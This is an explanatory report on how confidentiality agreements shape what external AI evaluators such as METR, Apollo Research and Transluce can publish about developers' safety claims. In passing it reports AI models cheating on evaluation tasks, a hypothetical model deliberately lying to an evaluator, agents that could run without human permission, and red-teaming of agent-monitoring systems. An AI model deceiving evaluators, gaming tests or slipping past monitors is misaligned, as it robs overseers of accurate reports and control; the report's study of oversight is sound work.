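# Confidentiality agreements and public dissent by external AI evaluators

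## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and why they sign confidentiality agreements

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its claims about their safety. Companies that build models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called developers. They run their own safety tests and describe them in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Some also write risk reports, longer arguments about how much danger their models pose, and may keep a fuller version private. Much of what external evaluators need to see is not public, so they sign a confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement), which limits what they may reveal.

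An evaluator working under such a contract may conclude that a developer's safety claim is wrong. Whether it can say so, and whether the public hears, depends partly on the contract's wording. It also depends partly on the evaluator's position, because the developer chooses who gets access and can choose someone else next time.

### The evaluators and what they see

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses free access to their models. Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people meant to control it.

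Commercial firms do this work too. In September 2026 the consulting company Accenture agreed to test Anthropic's models and safeguards through Faculty, its AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Governments have their own evaluators, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Commercial and government evaluators answer to different people. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* attributes differences in what evaluators disclose to their positions and interests.

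Evaluators' access to models varies even more than the types of evaluator. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, long before its public release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing the final checkpoint cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

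Earlier access helps with some of this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. It named its partners as METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards, so that they could measure its underlying capabilities. Several others could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. That text can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, which might not be apparent from the answers alone.

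Some evaluators review documents and methods instead of running tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to work out how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations, some of which led it to change the procedure.

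The newest arrangements place evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, meaning access to internal tools, data and staff close to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI has started narrower pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay with access to at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough). Transluce says plainly that this is not employee-like access.

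Embedded evaluators can learn from employees as well as documents. Anthropic expects them to speak directly to employees, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover employee discussions. An evaluator who can ask an engineer why a test was dropped will learn things that no file contains. Deeper access makes an evaluator better at finding a developer's mistakes, but it also means that the confidentiality agreement covers more of the evaluator's reasons for considering them mistakes.

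### How a confidentiality agreement works

The evaluator signs the agreement before receiving access. The agreement defines confidential information, often broadly. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, the definition includes the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. The evaluator promises to use this information only for the assessment and not to share it. The agreement typically exempts information that was already public, that the evaluator already knew, or that came from a third party who was free to share it.

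What evaluators can publish then depends on which rights the developer has kept. An approval right lets the developer block a report entirely, while a redaction right only lets it remove specified information. Evaluators in turn bargain for the right to tell the public what the developer withheld or refused and how that affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency".

### The case for confidentiality

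Some of what evaluators learn is dangerous to publish. Biosecurity and cybersecurity testers look for cases where a model gives real help to an attacker, and a full write-up of a successful test would give the same help to anyone who read it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. The other reason it gives is the commercial sensitivity of some information, such as information about computing and training.

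The commercial reason for confidentiality includes a safety argument. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about passages missing from a METR report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied that the information was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe. Publishing details that let every competitor learn how a leading company trains its models might do more harm than the risk described in the report.

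Still, the argument is a much stronger reason to keep methods confidential than verdicts. A rival could not copy anything from a statement that a model is riskier than its developer claims. A company that cared only about its lead would also make this argument, and outsiders could not test it without seeing the withheld material. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off.

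Security is a more mundane worry, and probably harder to dismiss. Each outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public AI models from METR and ran up a substantial bill in credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and made one failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, but it counted both as near-misses and increased its security spending.

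Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Remedies under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Confidentiality agreements also protect customers' privacy. An evaluator who studies how a model behaves in real use may read what customers typed into it, which those customers never agreed to share with outsiders. The developer cannot waive that privacy for them, however much it trusts the evaluator.

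A developer that could not rely on confidentiality would probably show outside evaluators less, leaving them with less to disagree with. Evaluators accept much of this reasoning. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* acknowledges that transparency sometimes trades off against security. Apollo Research limits what it shares of its own research in case it helps the wrong people, and restricts sensitive information to as few staff as is practical. Evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers, because a test loses much of its value once a company has seen the questions and can train a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might let each side protect its material from the other.

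A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the speed at which a company's AI is improving its own research bears directly on how soon people might lose control of the technology, and competitors would also like to know it.

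### METR's six confidentiality levels

An organisation that signs a confidentiality agreement relies on its staff to keep the information secret. METR has described how it manages this, in an account current to 17 February 2026. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels apply to access to unreleased models, METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Staff put the level at the front of channel names and document titles so that they don't have to remember what is secret.

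METR most tightly restricts information about what unreleased models can do, when it is evaluating them, and which developer built them. Only the researchers on a model's evaluation may know these facts, prompt the model, or read its output. They give each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. For each evaluation, they also make a secret copy of METR's testing code that other staff cannot open.

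New METR staff go through mock questioning to practise deflecting awkward questions. The policy warns them about calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays, and about betting on prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. It also warns that saying METR does *not* have access to something gives information away, because it narrows down what METR might have.

METR's rules on talking about developers affect dissent most directly. Staff may not comment on a company on the basis of non-public information, and they must back their comments with public evidence. They can point out that a company's published safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. They should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has anything close to a given capability, except in official communication. A METR researcher who learns under contract that a developer is wrong therefore cannot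 say so on a podcast. The criticism has to appear in a formal METR publication, subject to any rights the developer holds over it.

### What an evaluator can disagree about

An evaluator can disagree with a developer about at least four things: a measurement, the developer's reasoning from that measurement, whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and the decision to release the model. Some of these disagreements are much more serious than others.

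Anthropic's February 2026 risk report illustrates the difference between the first two. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. It concluded from the survey that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and therefore that the risk of this model, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development of any kind was very low. A critic of the measurement would ask whether the 16 people were representative or the questions clear. A critic of the reasoning could accept every survey answer and still deny that being unable to replace junior staff at one company is necessary, or sufficient, for a model to be considered low-risk.

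A threshold is a level of capability or risk that a developer names in advance, usually as the point at which it should take further precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These positions are consistent because a model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low. The headline "evaluator agrees risk is low" would leave out the disagreement about the threshold, while "evaluator says threshold crossed" would overstate it.

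Of the four headings, the decision whether to release a model depends least on what an evaluator can measure. It involves the model's benefits, what rivals are about to do, and how much risk is acceptable and to whom, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about release. METR describes its purpose as helping the public, governments and companies make informed decisions, which leaves the decisions to them. Anthropic maintains that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. Most of what evaluators can dispute therefore falls under the other three headings.

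All of this assumes that the developer has made a claim definite enough to be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents outside assessment largely as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations and claims. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather have evaluators produce evidence and publish enough of it for readers to reach their own view. An evaluator that did this could be useful without dissenting, since outsiders could use its evidence to contradict the developer or the evaluator itself.

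### Public dissent and its neighbours

In this report, public dissent means only a published statement by an evaluator that a developer's conclusion is wrong, unsupported or overstated.

Private criticism can make the same points as public dissent, but the public doesn't see it. It may still work very well. The gpt-oss reviewers got OpenAI to change its experiments, and OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, so the public account came from the developer. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The committee may act on those findings, but the public would have no way of knowing what it had read.

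A limitation stated in a published report reaches the same audience as public dissent, but it does not express disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement, a note on whether the developer removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. In it, METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is uncomfortable for a developer to see in print, but it describes what readers cannot check and does not accuse Anthropic of being wrong. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with the report's conclusions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template that would make such disclosures routine by setting out limitations and assumptions beside the findings. If every report included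 them, readers would have less reason to interpret any single one as a protest.

Silence is the hardest of these to interpret because it has many possible causes. The evaluator may have found nothing wrong, criticized privately, lacked the access to form a view, or never tested the model, or the developer may have blocked its report. Asking the evaluator will not always help, because a METR researcher who follows the confidentiality policy should give the same non-answer whether METR has spent a month with an unreleased model or has never seen it.

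## What the agreements let evaluators publish

A confidentiality agreement can forbid an evaluator from describing its terms, so readers of outside evaluations have often had to guess at them. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Evaluators have since begun to state their terms alongside their findings, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced new terms. The terms vary considerably, even between two evaluators working with the same company.

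### Approval rights

An approval right gives a developer the most control, because it covers the whole report. Under the excerpts from OpenAI, a tester may use its own work for research and academic publication, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some checking for accuracy is sensible, since an outsider can easily misread a company's test setup. But if an evaluator thinks one of OpenAI's safety claims is wrong, the two disagree about accuracy, and the clause lets OpenAI settle the disagreement.

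METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post on its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and the staff had an informal understanding that they would check for secrets and leave its conclusions about safety alone, and METR reported changing neither its conclusions nor its tone. METR could also freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then. However, OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

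The warning matters because METR's own measurement had largely failed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the test tasks so often that METR could not reliably estimate the length of task it could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. If those scores were still private, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion. OpenAI had little reason to block a reassuring conclusion, so an alarming one would be a harder test of the informal understanding.

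METR has also described what it removed from an earlier report, on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of these removals affected METR's conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic, too, could veto their review for METR and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments, but none of these changes altered a conclusion.

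These accounts suggest that developers have used their approval rights lightly. They are a biased sample, though, because an evaluator can only attach such a note to a report that the developer approved.

A milder arrangement lets the company decide which non-public facts can be published but leaves the writing to the evaluator. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Under this arrangement, a company cannot edit a conclusion it dislikes, but it can refuse to release the facts that would make the conclusion convincing.

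### Redaction rights

If an agreement allows redactions, the evaluator should still be able to publish its verdict, even if some of the evidence is removed. How much can be removed depends on the grounds for redaction that the agreement permits.

Anthropic announced the strongest terms for an evaluator on 15 October 2026, when it began giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It can do so only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

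The freedom to criticize redactions may protect dissent more than the narrow categories do. A developer will be more reluctant to cut an embarrassing paragraph if the evaluator can say publicly that the cut was unjustified. METR had already done something similar in March 2026, when it compared the full and published versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. The October terms let METR judge cuts to its own work in the same way, not just cuts to Anthropic's documents.

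Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish, so whether Anthropic can block a report may depend on which evaluator wrote it. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's grounds for redaction are broader. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, and so is the finding until the evaluator publishes it. Transluce describes this as a right to "request" redactions, but it seems to be stronger than that, because Transluce also lists the clause as an important restriction on its editorial control and has a procedure for appealing against redactions.

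*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's summary of the terms it negotiated with OpenAI. According to the summary, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo could cite this limit in a dispute, but it would be hard to enforce. Damaging findings about unreleased models usually rest on confidential evidence, so a company that disliked a finding could object to the evidence instead.

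### Why METR's November terms differ from Anthropic's October ones

On 5 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published its review of the automated R&D section of the company's August risk report. In the redaction statement, METR wrote that Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information" in the post. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used those rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The two descriptions do not match, because "any non-public information" is much broader than a few narrow categories.

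The most likely explanation is timing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so about four-fifths of that period had passed when Anthropic announced the new terms. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed a different section of the same risk report, state that METR engaged them before the announcement and expects different terms in future. The R&D review probably ran under an older agreement too, though apparently a better one than theirs, since METR's statement mentions redaction but not a veto.

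METR may have used "non-public information" as loose shorthand for the narrower categories, though that would be strange in a statement meant to tell readers what the developer could remove.

If timing is the explanation, METR's November publications are poor evidence of how the October terms work. A later section describes one in which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. To tell whether Anthropic could have made the same cuts under the narrower categories, readers would need to see a report that METR wrote entirely under the new agreement.

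### Publication delays

A developer may also be able to delay a report. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessment that give companies time to fix a problem before the evaluator makes it public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The protocols OpenAI announced in November include "responsible disclosure periods", a term from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits for a repair.

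If a finding would help attackers, it makes sense to delay publishing it until the company has fixed the safeguard. But a judgement that a safety case is unsupported gives attackers nothing to exploit, and delay may make it useless. If an evaluator believes a company lacks the evidence to justify releasing a model, but can't publish that view until after the release, nobody can act on the advice even if the evaluator is right.

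When a delay works as intended, the company fixes the fault before the report is published, so the report describes a problem that no longer exists. The delay is good for safety, but it makes it harder for the public to see that the company's original claim was false.

### Bans on results about unreleased models

The agreement Transluce signed bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its published results will cover only released models. The ban protects OpenAI's product plans and stops rivals from learning what the company can already build. It also keeps the public from seeing results about the models that may matter most, given the risks of internal use that Apollo Research describes.

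The 2025 contract excerpts from OpenAI have a similar effect. They define the outputs of non-public models as confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using those models. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date on which the tester proposes to publish. This part of the definition therefore stops applying to a model once OpenAI releases it, but the definition also covers "versions and snapshots". An early checkpoint, or a copy without safeguards, may never be released, so results from it could stay confidential long after the finished model is public. One of the excerpts ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

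Transluce's unredacted findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and critics doubt how independent that board is. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Those nine have obligations to investors as well as to the charitable mission. The count covers the whole board, and the committee might be more independent, depending on which directors sit on it.

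### Rules on what employees say

Some agreements restrict how evaluators who work inside a company can use what they hear there. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a fair case for this. An engineer may be joking, be wrong about another team's work, or describe a plan the company dropped months ago. Staff might also talk more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a public report as the company's position.

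The attestation rule most restricts the remarks that are most useful to a dissenting evaluator. When an employee contradicts an official safety claim, the company is asked to confirm that its own claim has a problem. A company acting in good faith might do so. If it refuses, Apollo has to find a log or document that shows the same thing, and can use the employee's account only as a hint about where to look.

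OpenAI also limits whom the evaluators can talk to by approving certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This lets the company protect unrelated secrets, but an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly probably won't do so if OpenAI has to be told first.

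### Approval of staff and escalation of disputes

OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It would have an obvious reason to refuse someone about to join a rival, but "conflicts of interest" is a looser ground that a company could stretch to exclude a known critic. Nothing in Transluce's account suggests that OpenAI has done this. Even without a refusal, an evaluator might leave its most outspoken researcher off the list to avoid an argument.

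Transluce can appeal past its contact at OpenAI, up to the Safety and Security Committee, so a cautious junior lawyer need not have the final say. But each appeal takes time, and the pilot lasts only six weeks. Everyone who hears an appeal belongs either to OpenAI or to the board of the foundation that controls it.

### The right to describe limits

An evaluator that cannot publish its evidence may still be able to tell readers that something is missing. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research do this, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's two planned reports will cover its methods, its conclusions, and the questions it could not assess. Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

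This right discourages the developer from using its other powers. OpenAI may decline an access request for any reason, but it knows that the refusal will appear in print. The 2025 excerpts offered much less protection because they classed the agreement's own terms as confidential. A tester bound by that clause could have lost a dispute over publication and been unable to say that it had needed permission.

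A description of limits is still a poor substitute for the finding. "OpenAI's redactions meaningfully affected our conclusions" could mean that the evaluator became less certain, or that it found something alarming and could not prove it in public. An evaluator that hints at which it means may break the agreement. The right to describe limits would also be of little use against a developer with a silent exit. This option, covered in the next section, lets a developer leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part.

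### The terms side by side

The table lists the main agreements, oldest first. For METR's and Goodfire's work with OpenAI, it gives the protocols OpenAI announced for all four of its embedded evaluators.

| Agreement | Can the developer block the report? | What can it redact? | Evaluator's rights and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Yes, by refusing written approval | Confidential information, including outputs of non-public models | The terms themselves are confidential |
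| METR with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, where conclusions rest on non-public information | Sensitive information, by informal understanding | METR disclosed the approval requirement |
| Jurkovic and colleagues for METR with Anthropic, published October 2026 | Yes | Any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR with Anthropic on automated R&D, published November 2026 | METR mentions no veto | Any non-public information | METR can say whether Anthropic redacted and whether findings depended on it |
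| Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR | No | Narrow categories defined in advance | METR can say whether a redaction was justified |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, October 2026 | More limited rights to publish than METR | – | Less access than METR |
| Apollo Research with OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo mentions no veto | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Staff remarks need attestation or independent proof; Apollo can report a refusal |
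| Transluce with OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes for results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce can report refused access; a board committee gets the full findings |
| METR with OpenAI, November 2026 | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information | First assessment covers one large training run |
| Goodfire with OpenAI, November 2026 | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

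Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments, although Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is probably the least likely of OpenAI's four arrangements to produce public dissent. METR has more independence. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for the selected run, which is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run yet.

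### One finding under four contracts

Suppose an unreleased model lies to an external evaluator about what it did during a task, and its chain of thought shows that it meant to. One of the developer's engineers then mentions over lunch that the developer's own monitoring caught the model doing the same thing a month ago. The developer claims in its safety case that the model has shown no sign of deception, and the evaluator wants to say publicly that this claim is wrong.

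Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is the evaluator's analysis of them. To publish, the evaluator must send OpenAI a draft and wait for written approval. OpenAI might give it, as it did for METR's reports, but it has no obligation to. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator can wait for the release and test the public version, though that version may no longer show the lying the evaluator found. The evaluator cannot explain the delay, because the contract terms are confidential too.

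Under Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its disagreement. It can require METR to remove a passage that falls into one of the agreed categories, which might cover part of the transcript if it reveals how Anthropic trains its models. METR can then tell readers about the cut and whether it was justified. Readers learn that METR thinks the safety case is wrong, though they may have to accept some of the proof without seeing it.

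**Transluce's agreement with OpenAI.** Transluce cannot publish the deception result at all, because it concerns an internal-only model. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full account and could demand a correction to the safety case. Transluce can look for the same behaviour in a released model and publish what it finds there. It may also say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, though it is unclear how much it could say without revealing the result. If the deception appears only in the unreleased model, the public report could be accurate but omit Transluce's most important finding.

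**Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.** The scope includes selected unreleased models, and the agreement's published summary mentions no ban on reporting results about them. Apollo can write that it disagrees with the safety case. OpenAI may ask it to remove the transcript as confidential, but Apollo can then say that evidence is missing and how this affects readers' ability to judge. The engineer's remark needs an attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal, or search the monitoring records it can access for the original alert, since finding it would mean Apollo need not rely on the engineer.

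The evidence and the evaluator's confidence are the same in all four cases. The public might still hear a clear accusation from METR about Anthropic's model and nothing from Transluce about an OpenAI model that did the same thing.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He made the pledge after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. When OpenAI announced its pilot two months later, AI safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of what Altman had promised.

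Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Her objection matters for dissent because an evaluator who sees only approved documents and approved people will mostly hear the company's own account of its safety.

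Apollo Research's earlier position supports the critics. In September it argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted a pilot with scoped access. It may well have judged that accepting partial access was the best way to get more later, but the pilot does not meet the standard Apollo had set.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the whitelist, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable points in defence of a first pilot, but they don't show that the evaluators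 have what Altman promised.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and he considers the evaluators credible. He also thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling that accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads the omission as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge, which was the stronger commitment.

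*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against their users. Under the 2025 contract terms, Apollo might have needed OpenAI's permission to make that statement.

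## How dependence on access shapes what evaluators say

A developer whose contract lets an evaluator publish freely can still choose not to invite that evaluator back. An evaluator that hopes to test future models therefore has a reason to choose its words carefully, even if nobody at the company mentions that it could lose access.

### What evaluators stand to lose

Access to unreleased models is the hardest thing for an evaluator to replace. METR's *Updates* put its new funding commitments at about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. METR could presumably pay for the public models that developers now let it use free, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model that a developer does not want to show it.

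METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that several labs let METR use their models for free for research, even when it is not evaluating anything for them. She also said that METR competes with the labs' soaring pay to hire people who might otherwise work there. Some of these researchers may later want jobs at the labs, which would give them a personal reason not to antagonize them.

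Commercial evaluators depend on developers for income too. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A month later, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but the people at Faculty who work on it might worry more about losing it. Financial auditors have had the same problem for much longer, and a later section covers the evidence on them.

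Some of the dependence is social. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic supplies METR's six-person team with workspace and equipment. This is probably good for security, but it puts the evaluators alongside the people whose claims they are judging. METR itself works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR says some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

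Good relations with a developer can also help an evaluator gain access. According to METR, an Anthropic staff member initiated the project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published a post about the work.

Dependence can affect what evaluators say even when they are honest. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI safety groups that rely on wealth from Anthropic to a research institute funded by the drug company whose products it tests. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the money still erodes the institute's capacity to say that a drug doesn't work. Selection could have a similar effect without changing anyone's behaviour. If developers keep inviting back the evaluators they find easy to work with,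 the field will slowly fill with them, and all of them will sincerely believe what they publish.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR has described this pressure in most detail in its account of its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. The report assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept this up against a determined effort to stop them.

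The process went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. Until it had approved any, it could withdraw through a silent exit.
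4. METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to veto it, though they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It did not ask for their approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies gave up real power in this exercise, because earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. Still, much of the evidence reached METR only because the companies offered it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists incidents that companies had reported privately, and their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It therefore wrote its public report knowing that it would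 probably need the same four companies' cooperation again within months, and that a company that felt badly treated could share less.

### Silent exit

METR prepared the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw without the public knowing. The rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) would also have barred METR's staff from hinting at the withdrawal.

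Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the most alarming private report had left. Readers would have seen an accurate report on the other four and concluded that the industry was safer than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but a report on four companies can't rule it out, and METR warned that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

METR let developers withdraw without publicity because it relies on good working relationships with them. This probably made recruitment easier, since a company's lawyers will more readily agree to a novel assessment if the company can leave quietly. A company that joins on those terms may then stay, and METR learns things it could not have learned if the company had refused. That seems a reasonable trade for a first attempt, but it becomes harder to defend once companies know what the process involves.

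### What METR left out

The relationships also affected smaller decisions, such as METR's relatively high bar for contesting redactions. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims. The report does not mark those cuts because METR flagged only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The report may therefore lack a fair amount of supporting evidence, despite its redaction statement that nothing else important to the conclusions is missing.

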